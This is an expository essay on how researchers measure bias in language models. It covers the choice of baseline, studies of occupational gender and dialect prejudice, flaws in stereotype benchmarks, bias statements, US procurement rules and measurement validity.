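|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 "she", 50 "he" | 20 women too many |
| US labour statistics | 87 "she", 13 "he" | 17 women too few |
| Gender should not be assumed | No "she" or "he" unless the user gives a gender | All 100 stories break the rule |

A larger sample would not settle the matter. With 100 stories, chance typically moves the count by about five if the true share is 50%, and by about three if it is 87%. Both gaps are much larger than that, so the same data are strong evidence that the model writes too many women by the equal-split standard and too few by the labour statistics. Closing either gap widens the other. If a developer retrained the model to write 50 women, it would meet the equal split but fall 37 stories short of the labour statistics, and all 100 stories would still break the third rule.

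The verdicts also depend on easily overlooked details, such as how the researcher counts stories that use "they". If the remaining 30 stories had used "they" and the researcher left them out, every nurse counted would be a woman, and the comparison with labour statistics would show too many women instead of too few.

People can give reasons for each standard, but none of those reasons comes from the 100 stories. Someone who worries that stories teach children which jobs are for women may want an equal split. Someone generating a realistic sample of the workforce needs labour figures, and must choose a country, a year and a definition of "nurse". Someone drafting a letter to a nurse they have never met has good reason not to guess the nurse's gender, since even a guess based on accurate statistics would be wrong for about one nurse in eight in the US.

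### Both numerical baselines are in use

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, use labour statistics as their standard. They had four versions of OLMo 3, an open language model, write stories about workers in 15 occupations, and compared the characters' gender with the share of women in each occupation in the 2025 US figures. The model wrote more women than the figures would predict in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Each stage of training after the first raised the odds of a female character, and by the end they were about three times those of the original model.

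The team describes this as a "female-preferential skew", but the skew exists only relative to the chosen baseline. If 30% of workers in a job are women and the model makes half of its characters in that job women, it overrepresents women by 20 percentage points relative to labour statistics but matches an equal split. The team also treated gender as binary to match the statistics, and had to compare "scientist" with a broad official category that includes the social sciences.

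In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) count a model as unbiased if it assigns each of 26 emotions equally often to men and women. They took 1,000 descriptions of people in various situations, swapped the gender in each, and asked six models what the person was feeling. They chose a 50:50 baseline because it is clear and consistent, and because no objective record of emotions by gender exists to compare with. They say they are not claiming that men and women actually express emotions equally.

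The team states its baseline plainly, so readers can check how far the models depart from it. The models hardly depart from it at all. Of the 155 comparisons in the main results, four are statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), and about eight would be expected by chance alone.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish two kinds of bias, depending on whether a model's picture is compared with the real world or an ideal one. They say that machine-learning research on demographic groups generally uses the ideal, on the premise that everyone deserves equal treatment. They study how models portray the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and for this they prefer the real world as the standard because countries do behave differently and owe their reputations partly to what they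 do.

This is a value judgement about when realism matters more than equality, and the team states its reasons. But a factual baseline was hard to find. In one test, the models had to pick the more "irresponsible" or "uncooperative" of two countries, and no official record covers those traits. The team built a reference ranking from the countries' votes. A government that votes against a resolution it considers reckless might fairly object that the ranking measures dissent.

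### When groups should be treated differently

Bias tests usually use equal treatment as the standard, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. A model that gives the same answer for both gets the law wrong. They also suggest that calling a girl a terrorist may do less harm than calling a Muslim person one, since only the second repeats a stereotype. They call the ability to distinguish groups where it matters "difference awareness".

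Wang and colleagues sort bias tests into descriptive ones, which depend on facts, normative ones, which depend on values, and correlation tests, which only measure associations. The draft question is descriptive and the terrorist example is normative. A measured link between "nurse" and "she" would be a correlation, which wouldn't establish how the model ought to behave. The team tested ten models on 16,000 questions they had written, covering eight scenarios. They found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness and that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire. This would be expected if such methods teach models to ignore group membership in general, because a model that ignores it can't answer the draft question.

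### Predicting a choice and making one

Bhargava and colleagues, at Amazon, separately ask a model a descriptive and a normative question about the same scenario. Each of the 697 scenarios in their benchmark, published in November 2026, has two candidates with identical qualifications. One belongs to a historically privileged group, in most cases White men, and the other to a marginalised group, such as Black working-class women. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. The descriptive question is who is likely to be chosen or to get the better outcome, and the normative question is who should be chosen or get it. A second model labels each answer as favouring one candidate or treating them equally. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 98.8% of a sample of 720 answers.

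The main score is a subtraction:

separation = (share of equal verdicts on "should" questions) − (share of equal verdicts on "likely" questions)

A model that always predicts discrimination but never discriminates would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55, Claude Opus 4.6 +0.52 and GPT-5.5 −0.14. Sonnet gave equal verdicts on 79% of the "should" questions, which implies about 24% on the "likely" ones. These scores are not a guide to the companies' current products, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which the team used to judge answers.

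GPT-5.5 gave equal verdicts to most questions of both kinds, so its negative score does not mean that it discriminates more than the others. But in hiring and housing, only the "should" question ended with an instruction to select one candidate, so GPT-5.5 chose a candidate more often when asked who should win than when asked who was likely to. Without the instruction, it scored +0.02. Wording affected other models too. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" shifted a model's average by up to 0.46.

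When made to choose between two equally qualified people, all six models favoured whoever came first on the page. After the team averaged over both orders, all six leaned towards the marginalised candidate in hiring. This lean is a bias under the team's own target of equal treatment. The team defends the target on the grounds that the candidates are identical in every stated qualification, and that US law forbids employers to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. But it acknowledges that the target is contested. Supporters of affirmative action and followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, may hold that the marginalised candidate should win a tie.

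The separation score from Bhargava and colleagues has equal treatment built into it, although they argue that it is meaningful on either theory because it ignores which candidate a model favours. Suppose a model always predicts that the privileged candidate will win and always selects the marginalised one when asked who should win. It distinguishes perfectly between prediction and decision, and on the affirmative-action view its decisions are correct. Yet it never gives an equal verdict, so its separation is 0, the same as for a model that picks the privileged candidate every time. Readers can identify the score's built-in standard because the team published the formula and named the target.

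### Does stating a standard only move the dispute?

A sceptic might accept the argument so far but doubt that it achieves much, because people who used to disagree about whether the nurse stories were biased will now disagree about the baseline. Danks and London concede something similar about self-driving cars. Some people think a car should minimise deaths wherever they occur, and others think it may give extra weight to its passengers, so someone will call the car biased whichever rule engineers choose.

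Stating the standard will not make these people agree, but they can then accept that 70 stories used "she" and that about 87% of nurses are women, and argue about which comparison matters. They can also check each other for consistency. A researcher might judge engineers against an equal split, which calls for more women, but judge nurses against labour statistics, when an equal split would call for fewer. That researcher needs a reason for switching standards, and readers could easily miss the switch unless the researcher states both baselines.

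*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises the more serious objection that some standards should not be imposed on people at all. It describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after accounting for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it deepens an unjust inequality.

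According to the paper, calling an algorithm biased in a law, a guideline or a campaign amounts to a moral demand that someone fix it, and such demands are permissible only if no one could reasonably disagree with them. The paper argues that the dominant accounts of bias fail this test because they assume an egalitarian view of justice and assume that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong. It proposes a narrower definition, under which an algorithm is biased only if its use wrongly creates or deepens an unjust inequality and no one could reasonably deny this.

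This argument concerns which standards people with power may enforce, and it supports the demand that they state their standards. The paper's own test is not neutral, however, because it selects the least demanding reasonable theory when reasonable people disagree. In the lending case, that would tend to leave the algorithm as it is, and someone who thinks the minority has already waited too long could reasonably disagree.

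### A rival standard in US procurement

The charge that bias research reflects a single political outlook has some basis. Blodgett and colleagues want work on racial bias to "interrogate and dismantle" the structural conditions behind racial hierarchies, including the power relations between technologists and racialised communities. Readers who reject this account of society will reject the research programme based on it, but they can still accept the separate request that researchers state their values, whether conservative or not.

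The US government adopted its own standard on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them.

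The order defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often races or sexes appear in outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism". Some tests in the 2020 survey drew on these concepts. For instance, the Word Embedding Association Test adapts a psychological measure of unconscious bias. The order therefore treats concepts that some researchers use to find bias as a source of bias.

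The order is in force, and agencies are still writing it into their contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions in December 2025 under the title *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The instructions restate the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too. The instructions lapse after two years unless OMB extends them.

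On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and other terms in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency then issued rules, effective 19 October, that took some of the public comments into account (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

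The order conflicts with bias research on some points and agrees with it on others. It condemns discrimination by race or sex, and Bhargava and colleagues likewise count it as a failure when a model prefers either of two equally qualified candidates. Researchers also report bias in favour of women and minorities, not only against them. Gadhia and colleagues found a skew towards women, and the Amazon team found one towards marginalised candidates. The order also lets developers build ideological judgements into a model if users can readily see them, and vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

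But calling a standard neutral does not make it neutral. The order gives DEI as an example of a dogma without explaining how to recognise others, so an official needs a further standard to decide which other ideas are dogmas. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts, so it does not settle how many of the nurses in short stories should be women. An official might regard training a model to make the nurse a woman in 50 of 100 stories as manipulating how often the sexes appear, but could say the same of training it to do so in 87.

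OMB lets agencies ask vendors for the methods and results of the vendors' own bias tests, but it does not specify a baseline for those tests. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the instructions for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. If one vendor's model writes 50 women and another's writes 87, each vendor could choose a baseline that allows it to report that its model is unbiased.

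## Who is harmed, and in what way

A stated baseline lets readers work out how far a system departs from its target, but not whom the departure hurts. A specific claim of harm has four parts: what the system does, which people it affects, how it harms them, and why that is wrong. "This hiring tool is biased against women" leaves these parts vague. A specific claim would be that the tool ranks women's CVs below equally strong ones from men, that women who apply therefore get fewer interviews, and that this is wrong because an applicant's sex has no bearing on the job. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state such value judgments even when they seem obvious.

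Each part of a claim about harm needs its own support. An experiment can show how the tool ranks CVs, but showing who lost out requires interview records, and showing why that is wrong requires a moral argument. A critic might accept the experiment's result but doubt that any employer follows the tool's ranking.

### Text about a group and text by its members

"Racial bias" can mean bias against the people a text is about or against the people who wrote it, and fixing one may not fix the other. Suppose a website's filter gives "Jamal is furious" a higher toxicity score than "Jake is furious". Its engineers can close that gap by deleting names before the filter runs. But a post in African-American English that contains no names will get the same score as before, so the filter could still fail a test for dialect bias.

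The victims also differ. Jamal may never visit the site, and the filter hurts him only if someone reads or acts on its output. The person who wrote the dialect post is a user, and the filter removes what they wrote. To document the harm, a researcher would have to study readers and decision-makers in Jamal's case and count removed posts in the dialect case.

### The case of African-American English

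Blodgett and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with research on African-American English. Several teams had found that parsers, language identifiers and programs that label parts of speech work less well on text with features of the dialect. Others had found that toxicity detectors rate such text as more offensive. Both groups described a racial bias, but those who studied parsers and similar tools pointed only to the gap in performance.

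The toxicity researchers added that high toxicity scores might give people a worse opinion of the dialect and lead sites to remove more of its speakers' posts, leaving those speakers less room to take part. Speakers might also have to change how they write to avoid having their posts removed or being looked down on.

According to Blodgett and colleagues, neither group drew on research about the dialect and racial hierarchy that explains why these effects are likely and why they matter. Linguists have shown for decades that African-American English follows grammatical rules, yet many people still regard it as bad English and its speakers as linguistically inadequate. Schools and landlords penalise speakers for it, and courts misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A program that mistakes a verb for a noun adds little to this stigma, but one that marks an inoffensive post as offensive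 stigmatises speakers further by treating the dialect itself as offensive. If the site then hides the post, it also silences them.

Poor accuracy can also exclude people, so the contrast is not absolute. If a company analyses public opinion using only tweets identified as English, and its language identifier fails more often on African-American English, the analysis will underrepresent Black users. Neglect can also be a business decision. Blodgett and colleagues retell an account from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* in which an Apple employee working on the voice assistant Siri asked about African-American English, and his boss replied that Apple's products were for the premium market.

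The evidence for silencing is also less direct than the evidence for higher scores, because a score does not show that a site removed anything or that anyone stopped posting. The research on racial hierarchy makes both plausible, but someone would still have to measure them.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models link the dialect to bad character when nobody mentions race. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. In the adapted version, the model reads a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be", filled with a text in one dialect or the other. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when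 I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers then compare how probable a word such as "lazy" is after each version:

association = average of log(probability after African-American English ÷ probability after standard English)

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect text and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Zero means the dialect makes no difference.

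The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It used 2,019 tweets paired with translations into standard English, and a set of unpaired tweets because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the team asked about African Americans directly, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since 1933.

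The team also asked the models for hypothetical decisions. The models linked African-American English with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African-American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second. These figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

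The paired tweets are good evidence that dialect causes the difference, because their meaning stays the same. Experiments with Appalachian English and with noisy text also indicated that a general negative response to dialects or errors could not explain the results. The hypothetical trials are weaker evidence of harm. Hofmann and colleagues describe lower-prestige jobs and extra convictions as allocational harms, but no court decides a case on one tweet, and nobody went to prison. The experiment shows a risk that would become a harm if someone used a model to make these decisions.

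Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards answers they prefer, did little to improve the adjectives that models associated with the dialect. Crowd workers rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For direct questions about African Americans, the average rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3, trained without such feedback, to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, trained with it. For the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be due to chance. The gap more than doubled, but only because the direct answers improved. A developer who tested only those answers would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

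### Newer tests of dialect

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Ratings favoured standard English even when a model was given one tweet at a time, though mostly by small to moderate amounts. The gap grew when the model was given both tweets together; for DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. This matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to compare applicants.

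In these comparisons, telling the model each tweet's dialect widened the gap further for two of the three models. This finding is compatible with the earlier study, although Kondapally and colleagues present it as contrary. Hofmann's team asked about African Americans as people, while Kondapally's team named the dialect, and a model can learn to praise the people and still rate their dialect as inarticulate.

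The team then trained one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the standard one. This training narrowed the gap on half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the matched-guise method to housing. They gave ten models 260 sentences, each in four versions: standard American English, African-American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured the probability the models gave to various adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were on average roughly 17% more probable after African-American English and 13% more probable after Pidgin.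 They were less probable after Nigerian Standard English, so the models did not penalise every Nigerian variety.

The result for African-American English is clearer, because positive adjectives also became less probable. After Pidgin, positive adjectives became more probable, and for a roommate the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" rose by similar amounts. This looks partly like poor processing of unfamiliar text. That explanation is less likely for the word "foreign", which became more than twice as probable for a neighbour who used Pidgin.

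Abdullah and Orji also report that the models penalised neighbours and roommates who spoke Nigerian Standard English. But they based this on an average of scores for good and bad adjectives, and the average fell mainly because bad adjectives became less probable, which favours the speaker. All the effects were small, only modestly larger than those from a control that swapped trivial preferences such as liking red or blue. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. Neither they nor Kondapally's team tested the strongest current commercial models.

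A difference between dialects can also be hard to classify as a harm. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models gave higher probability to continuations in standard English, even after a text in African-American English. When the models had to pick a continuation after dialect text, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time. Someone drafting a cover letter may want standard English back, but a playwright loses something if the model changes the characters' speech. The probabilities are the same for both users, so anyone claiming harm has to specify which user is harmed.

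### What is wrong with the salmon

Many researchers test for stereotypes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined whether the items in four of them measure stereotyping at all. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether a language model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence or an alternative. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, are the sets of pronoun sentences about occupations described earlier.

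The title comes from an item in StereoSet. The item gives a model the sentence "I really like Norweigan salmon" and two continuations to choose between. In one, an exchange student becomes the star of the school's art shows and drama performances, and in the other, the star of the football team. StereoSet labels the first continuation a stereotype and the second an anti-stereotype, and it categorizes the item under race.

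Almost everything about this item is faulty. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and Norwegians are not a historically disadvantaged group. The opening sentence is about salmon, and neither continuation has anything to do with it. "Norwegian" is also misspelt. It is unclear which continuation a good model should prefer, yet choosing the one about art shows still counts as evidence of racial bias.

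The researchers sorted such faults by whether an item lacks a clear idea of stereotyping or fails to measure that idea properly. An item in CrowS-Pairs about betting on a Scottish or an American horse lacks a clear idea of stereotyping because neither group has power over the other. So does one in StereoSet about whether a civil servant was a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart, because it expresses no harmful belief. Measurement faults include spelling mistakes, pairs that differ in several ways at once, and comparisons between unlike groups, such as lawyers and Black people.

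Four of the researchers checked random samples of 100 items from each set, and all 120 items in Winogender.

| Benchmark | Items with no fault | Items with no fault, or only basic errors such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough to find the answer | 38% | 48% |
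| WinoBias, answer needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

One missing comma is enough to fail an item, but the low figures are mainly due to more serious faults. The last column shows that about 93% of the items in CrowS-Pairs would still have such a fault if every typo were corrected. The sets that researchers wrote themselves cover only occupations and gender, but they did much better than the crowdsourced ones.

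Bad items can also push the total in one direction. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs treat a model as unbiased if it prefers the stereotyped sentence half of the time. In one CrowS-Pairs item, the model chooses whether Vince was "poor" or "rich", "so he had very little money". Any competent model will choose "poor" because "rich" makes no sense there, but that choice counts as the stereotype. If 20 of 100 items were like this and a model split evenly on the other 80, it would score 60% and look biased.

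A test item can also miss a harm by varying the wrong words. One item in StereoSet compares "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean". The harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which devalues care work and casts men as uninterested parents. The item can't detect that belief because it never mentions fathers. A researcher would have been more likely to notice this after first writing down who is harmed and how.

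### Harm as an effect of speech

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to provide the clear definitions that those benchmarks lacked. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. A speaker who utters the words "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, which Austin called the illocutionary act. If someone then passes the salt, that result is a perlocutionary effect.

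Corvi and colleagues treat a system's output as an act, such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasure. They treat representational harm as the effect of that act, which always includes strengthening a harmful social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status or opportunity than others.

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and different from other people, and treats a trait as the mark of a real member | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
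| Demeaning | Takes power from a group by setting it apart, without treating a trait as the mark of a real member | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
| Erasure | Ignores differences that matter socially, or denies that a group exists | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

The team divides these acts into about three dozen narrower patterns, such as insulting a group, comparing its members to animals or children, and denying that it suffered. Admiring a group for being "so brave" also counts as demeaning if it reduces the members to that one trait.

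When the moderation filter labels an inoffensive post offensive, that is an act a researcher can find in the output. Speakers' withdrawal from public discussion is an effect, and Corvi and colleagues point out that nobody can measure it from outputs alone. They suggest studying people's behaviour over time. A study that reports only toxicity scores therefore has no direct evidence of silencing.

The account does not easily cover harms that emerge only across many texts. A story about a nurse called Anna does not stereotype anyone, but 100 such stories without a single male nurse might. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look at individual outputs and leave patterns across many outputs to later work.

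Blodgett and colleagues also define an output as strengthening a harmful hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, whether or not it later changes what people believe. Others might want to test whether it does. A sceptic could reply that an output can't strengthen a hierarchy if nobody reads it.

Some of the categories also depend on contested values. The team classifies the claim that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" as a form of erasure, because it leaves out differences in what people need. Many people who make this claim see equal treatment as the fair standard. A researcher who uses the taxonomy takes a side in that dispute and should tell readers so.

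### Why there is no general cure for stereotypes

Devinney (2025) argues in *Power(ful) Associations* that nobody can completely remove stereotypes from a general-purpose system, and that removal will probably be only partial even in a system built for one purpose. Stereotypes vary between cultures and change over time. Members of the same group also experience stereotypes differently and want language technology to represent them in different ways.

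Devinney's main example is another StereoSet item, about how girls differ from boys. The benchmark labels "soft" as the stereotype and "determined" as its opposite. But "determined" fits a second stereotype, of the woman who must excel at everything, and can imply that girls need determination because they lack boys' natural ability. Softness is also a stereotype mainly of white and East Asian women. Black women are more often stereotyped as strong or angry, so "determined" may not correct a stereotype about them. A developer who trained a model to replace "soft" with "determined" would improve its score but could leave some women no better off.

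This is a good argument against fixed lists of stereotypes and their opposites. It does not show that every improvement is an illusion, and Devinney says researchers should keep reducing harm. It is harder to say where the criticism stops. If both "soft" and "determined" are suspect, a critic could probably find a stereotype behind almost any adjective for women, and a developer would have no way to choose between them. Devinney answers that researchers must accept some ambiguity and pay attention to who has power in the setting where people use the system. A developer still has to release something, and narrowing the claim to one system and its users helps with that.

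### The bias statement

The Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP tried to make such narrowing routine. For its 2020 meeting, it asked all authors to include a bias statement explaining how their work relates to the social context in which people use NLP systems. Su Lin Blodgett, the lead author of the 2020 survey, co-wrote *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021), which gives recommendations for these statements. The workshop also recruited some reviewers from the humanities and social sciences, although NLP experts did most of the reviewing.

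A weak statement for the moderation filter might read:

> Toxicity filters can show racial bias. Millions of people depend on these systems, so detecting and reducing this bias is important.

Nobody could disagree with this, and almost any measurement would fit it. A strong statement for the same filter might read:

The filter hides comments on a news site if their toxicity score is above 0.8. It is biased if it hides comments in African-American English more often than versions in standard English that speakers of both dialects judge equally polite. This harms people who write in African-American English, most of whom are Black Americans. Their comments are kept out of the discussion, and labeling those comments toxic repeats the false belief that their English is offensive. This is wrong because nobody should have to give up their dialect to take part in public debate, and hiding a polite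 comment protects no one. The study counts hidden comments but does not test whether people stop commenting.

The strong version determines what the researcher has to measure. If the filter scores a standard comment at 0.50 and its dialect version at 0.60, both stay up, but at 0.75 and 0.85 the filter hides the dialect version. The gap is 0.10 in both cases, so a study that reported only average scores could miss the harm. The strong version also gives critics specific claims to challenge. They could dispute the judgements of politeness, or argue that reducing abuse justifies wrongly hiding some comments.

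### Whether statements become a formality

Authors can add a bias statement after finishing their experiments, copy it from an earlier paper and change nothing else. Devinney similarly warns against treating reflection as a "checkbox" to tick once the data have been gathered and analysed, and wants researchers to reconsider their questions and methods at every stage. Devinney's paper appeared at the workshop in 2025 and includes a bias statement, so the practice had lasted five years, but that does not show that it changed how anyone designed a study.

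The weak statement above would be a formality, since the study would be the same without it. The strong one gives the reason for counting hidden comments instead of averaging scores. Reviewers can test a statement by asking which measurements it rules out. Even a statement added late has some use, because it lets readers see whether the harm and the measurement match. But if a workshop checks only that a statement is present, researchers can meet the requirement with a formality.

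### What practitioners need

People who evaluate products also have practical reasons to want to know who is harmed and how. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners, half of them at large technology companies, who test systems built on language models. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using public datasets, benchmarks or other tools for measuring representational harms.

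The most common complaints were that a test did not measure what it was supposed to and that it did not fit the product. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on the interviews, reports that 11 of the 12 practitioners raised each complaint. One examined a dataset meant for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many items merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for conversations at work but had only tests for general chat. Half worried that a model might have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training.

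Practitioners also need to know what a result means and what to do about it. One described getting a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Another gave low priority to measuring harms that the team didn't know how to reduce. Some reported that colleagues saw no point in looking for demeaning output, because models trained to behave well rarely produce it. The dialect experiments give reason to doubt this, since the models gave flattering answers about African Americans but still linked their dialect to bad character.

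A small study like this can identify problems but not show how common they are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 possible participants but interviewed only one of them. They found their other participants through contacts, social media and referrals. They say that people who had struggled with public tests were probably more likely to take part.

Clear statements of harm would not solve every problem the practitioners described. Some could not use a dataset because of its licence, and others could not send customers' data to an outside tool or had no time to search for a suitable test. Harvey and colleagues recommend that researchers define the harm separately from the test, explain how to interpret scores, and build tests in parts that others can replace. A company with a workplace assistant could then keep the definition of stereotyping and write new items about meetings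 and performance reviews, though it would have to check again that the items measure stereotyping as defined.

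## Whether bias can be measured without a theory of the social group

A bias statement names the people a system harms, who in work on gender are usually "women". Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, argue that researchers also need to explain whom the word covers. A researcher who reports that a hiring tool harms women could mean applicants who describe themselves as women, applicants with names such as Amy and Lisa, or applicants whom an employer takes to be women. These groups mostly overlap, but not completely, so a study has to pick one to count.

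The call for a theory of gender, which adds to the 2020 critique, could mean only that researchers should state which group they counted. It could also mean that they should work out what gender is before they measure gender bias at all, which would pause much of the field's work.

### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge people who evaluate AI systems to learn from them. The team, which includes three of the four people who wrote the 2020 survey, adapts a framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. It has four levels, illustrated here with gender:

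1. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. "Gender" can refer to a person's sense of who they are, to how others see them, to their legal status and to much else.
2. The systematised concept is the meaning a study will use, spelled out in terms of things a researcher can observe. A team might choose "the gender a person gives in a survey" and decide to distinguish women, men and nonbinary people.
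3. The instrument is the procedure for finding out, in this case a survey question and a rule for sorting the answers.
4. The measurements are the results, such as 100 women, 100 men and 20 nonbinary people.

Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. The crowd workers behind StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for example, had no detailed definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one. The same can happen with gender when a team runs a list of names through a lookup tool that sorts them into "male" and "female". The results depend on the assumptions that there are two genders and that a first name reveals a person's gender, though no one on the team decided on either.

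Writing the definition down also lets more people challenge it. A nonbinary job applicant who can't read the team's code can still object to the sentence "we classed applicants as women or men by their first names."

A measurement is valid to the extent that it captures what the researcher set out to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat validity as a matter of degree and describe seven ways to test it, which Wallach and colleagues also use. The table applies these tests to a team's use of first names as a proxy for the gender people would give in a survey.

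| Test | Question | First names as a proxy for self-described gender |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Nearly everyone called Lisa comes out as a woman, so the labels look fine at a glance |
| Content validity | Does the instrument cover the concept, and only the concept? | A tool that can answer only "woman" or "man" leaves out everyone else |
| Convergent validity | Do the results match those of a measure that researchers have already validated? | The team can compare the labels with people's own answers |
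| Discriminant validity | Do the results pick up a different concept? | If the tool does badly on Chinese names, a gender gap may partly reflect national origin |
| Predictive validity | Do the results predict related facts from outside the measure? | The labels should help to predict which pronouns people use for themselves |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what researchers already know? | The labels should reproduce a well-established pay gap |
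| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the results? | A company that addresses customers by inferred gender will misgender some of them |

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Tools that infer gender from names are an example. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey by Lockhart and colleagues in which 19,924 scholars reported their own identities. Every gender tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary scholars. A team that checked one tool against another would have missed the problem, because none of the tools had a label for nonbinary people.

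Jacobs and Wallach also look at reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements of an unchanged concept give the same result. If someone answers "man" in one survey and "woman" in another five years later, the question may still be reliable, because the person's gender may have changed. In that case, a tool that infers gender from names would give the same answer both times if the person kept their name, and would be wrong at least once.

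### Why a comparison needs a rule of membership

A measure of group bias compares what happens to different groups, so the researcher needs a rule for who belongs to which group. Any such rule depends on assumptions about how many groups there are, what puts a person in one, who decides, and whether membership can change. Two rules that sort people differently can produce different bias scores for the same system outputs.

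The argument doesn't cover every kind of fairness. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so a researcher can compare two applicants without assigning either to a group. But Jacobs and Wallach point out that people also disagree about what makes two applicants similar, so the researcher still relies on a contested concept.

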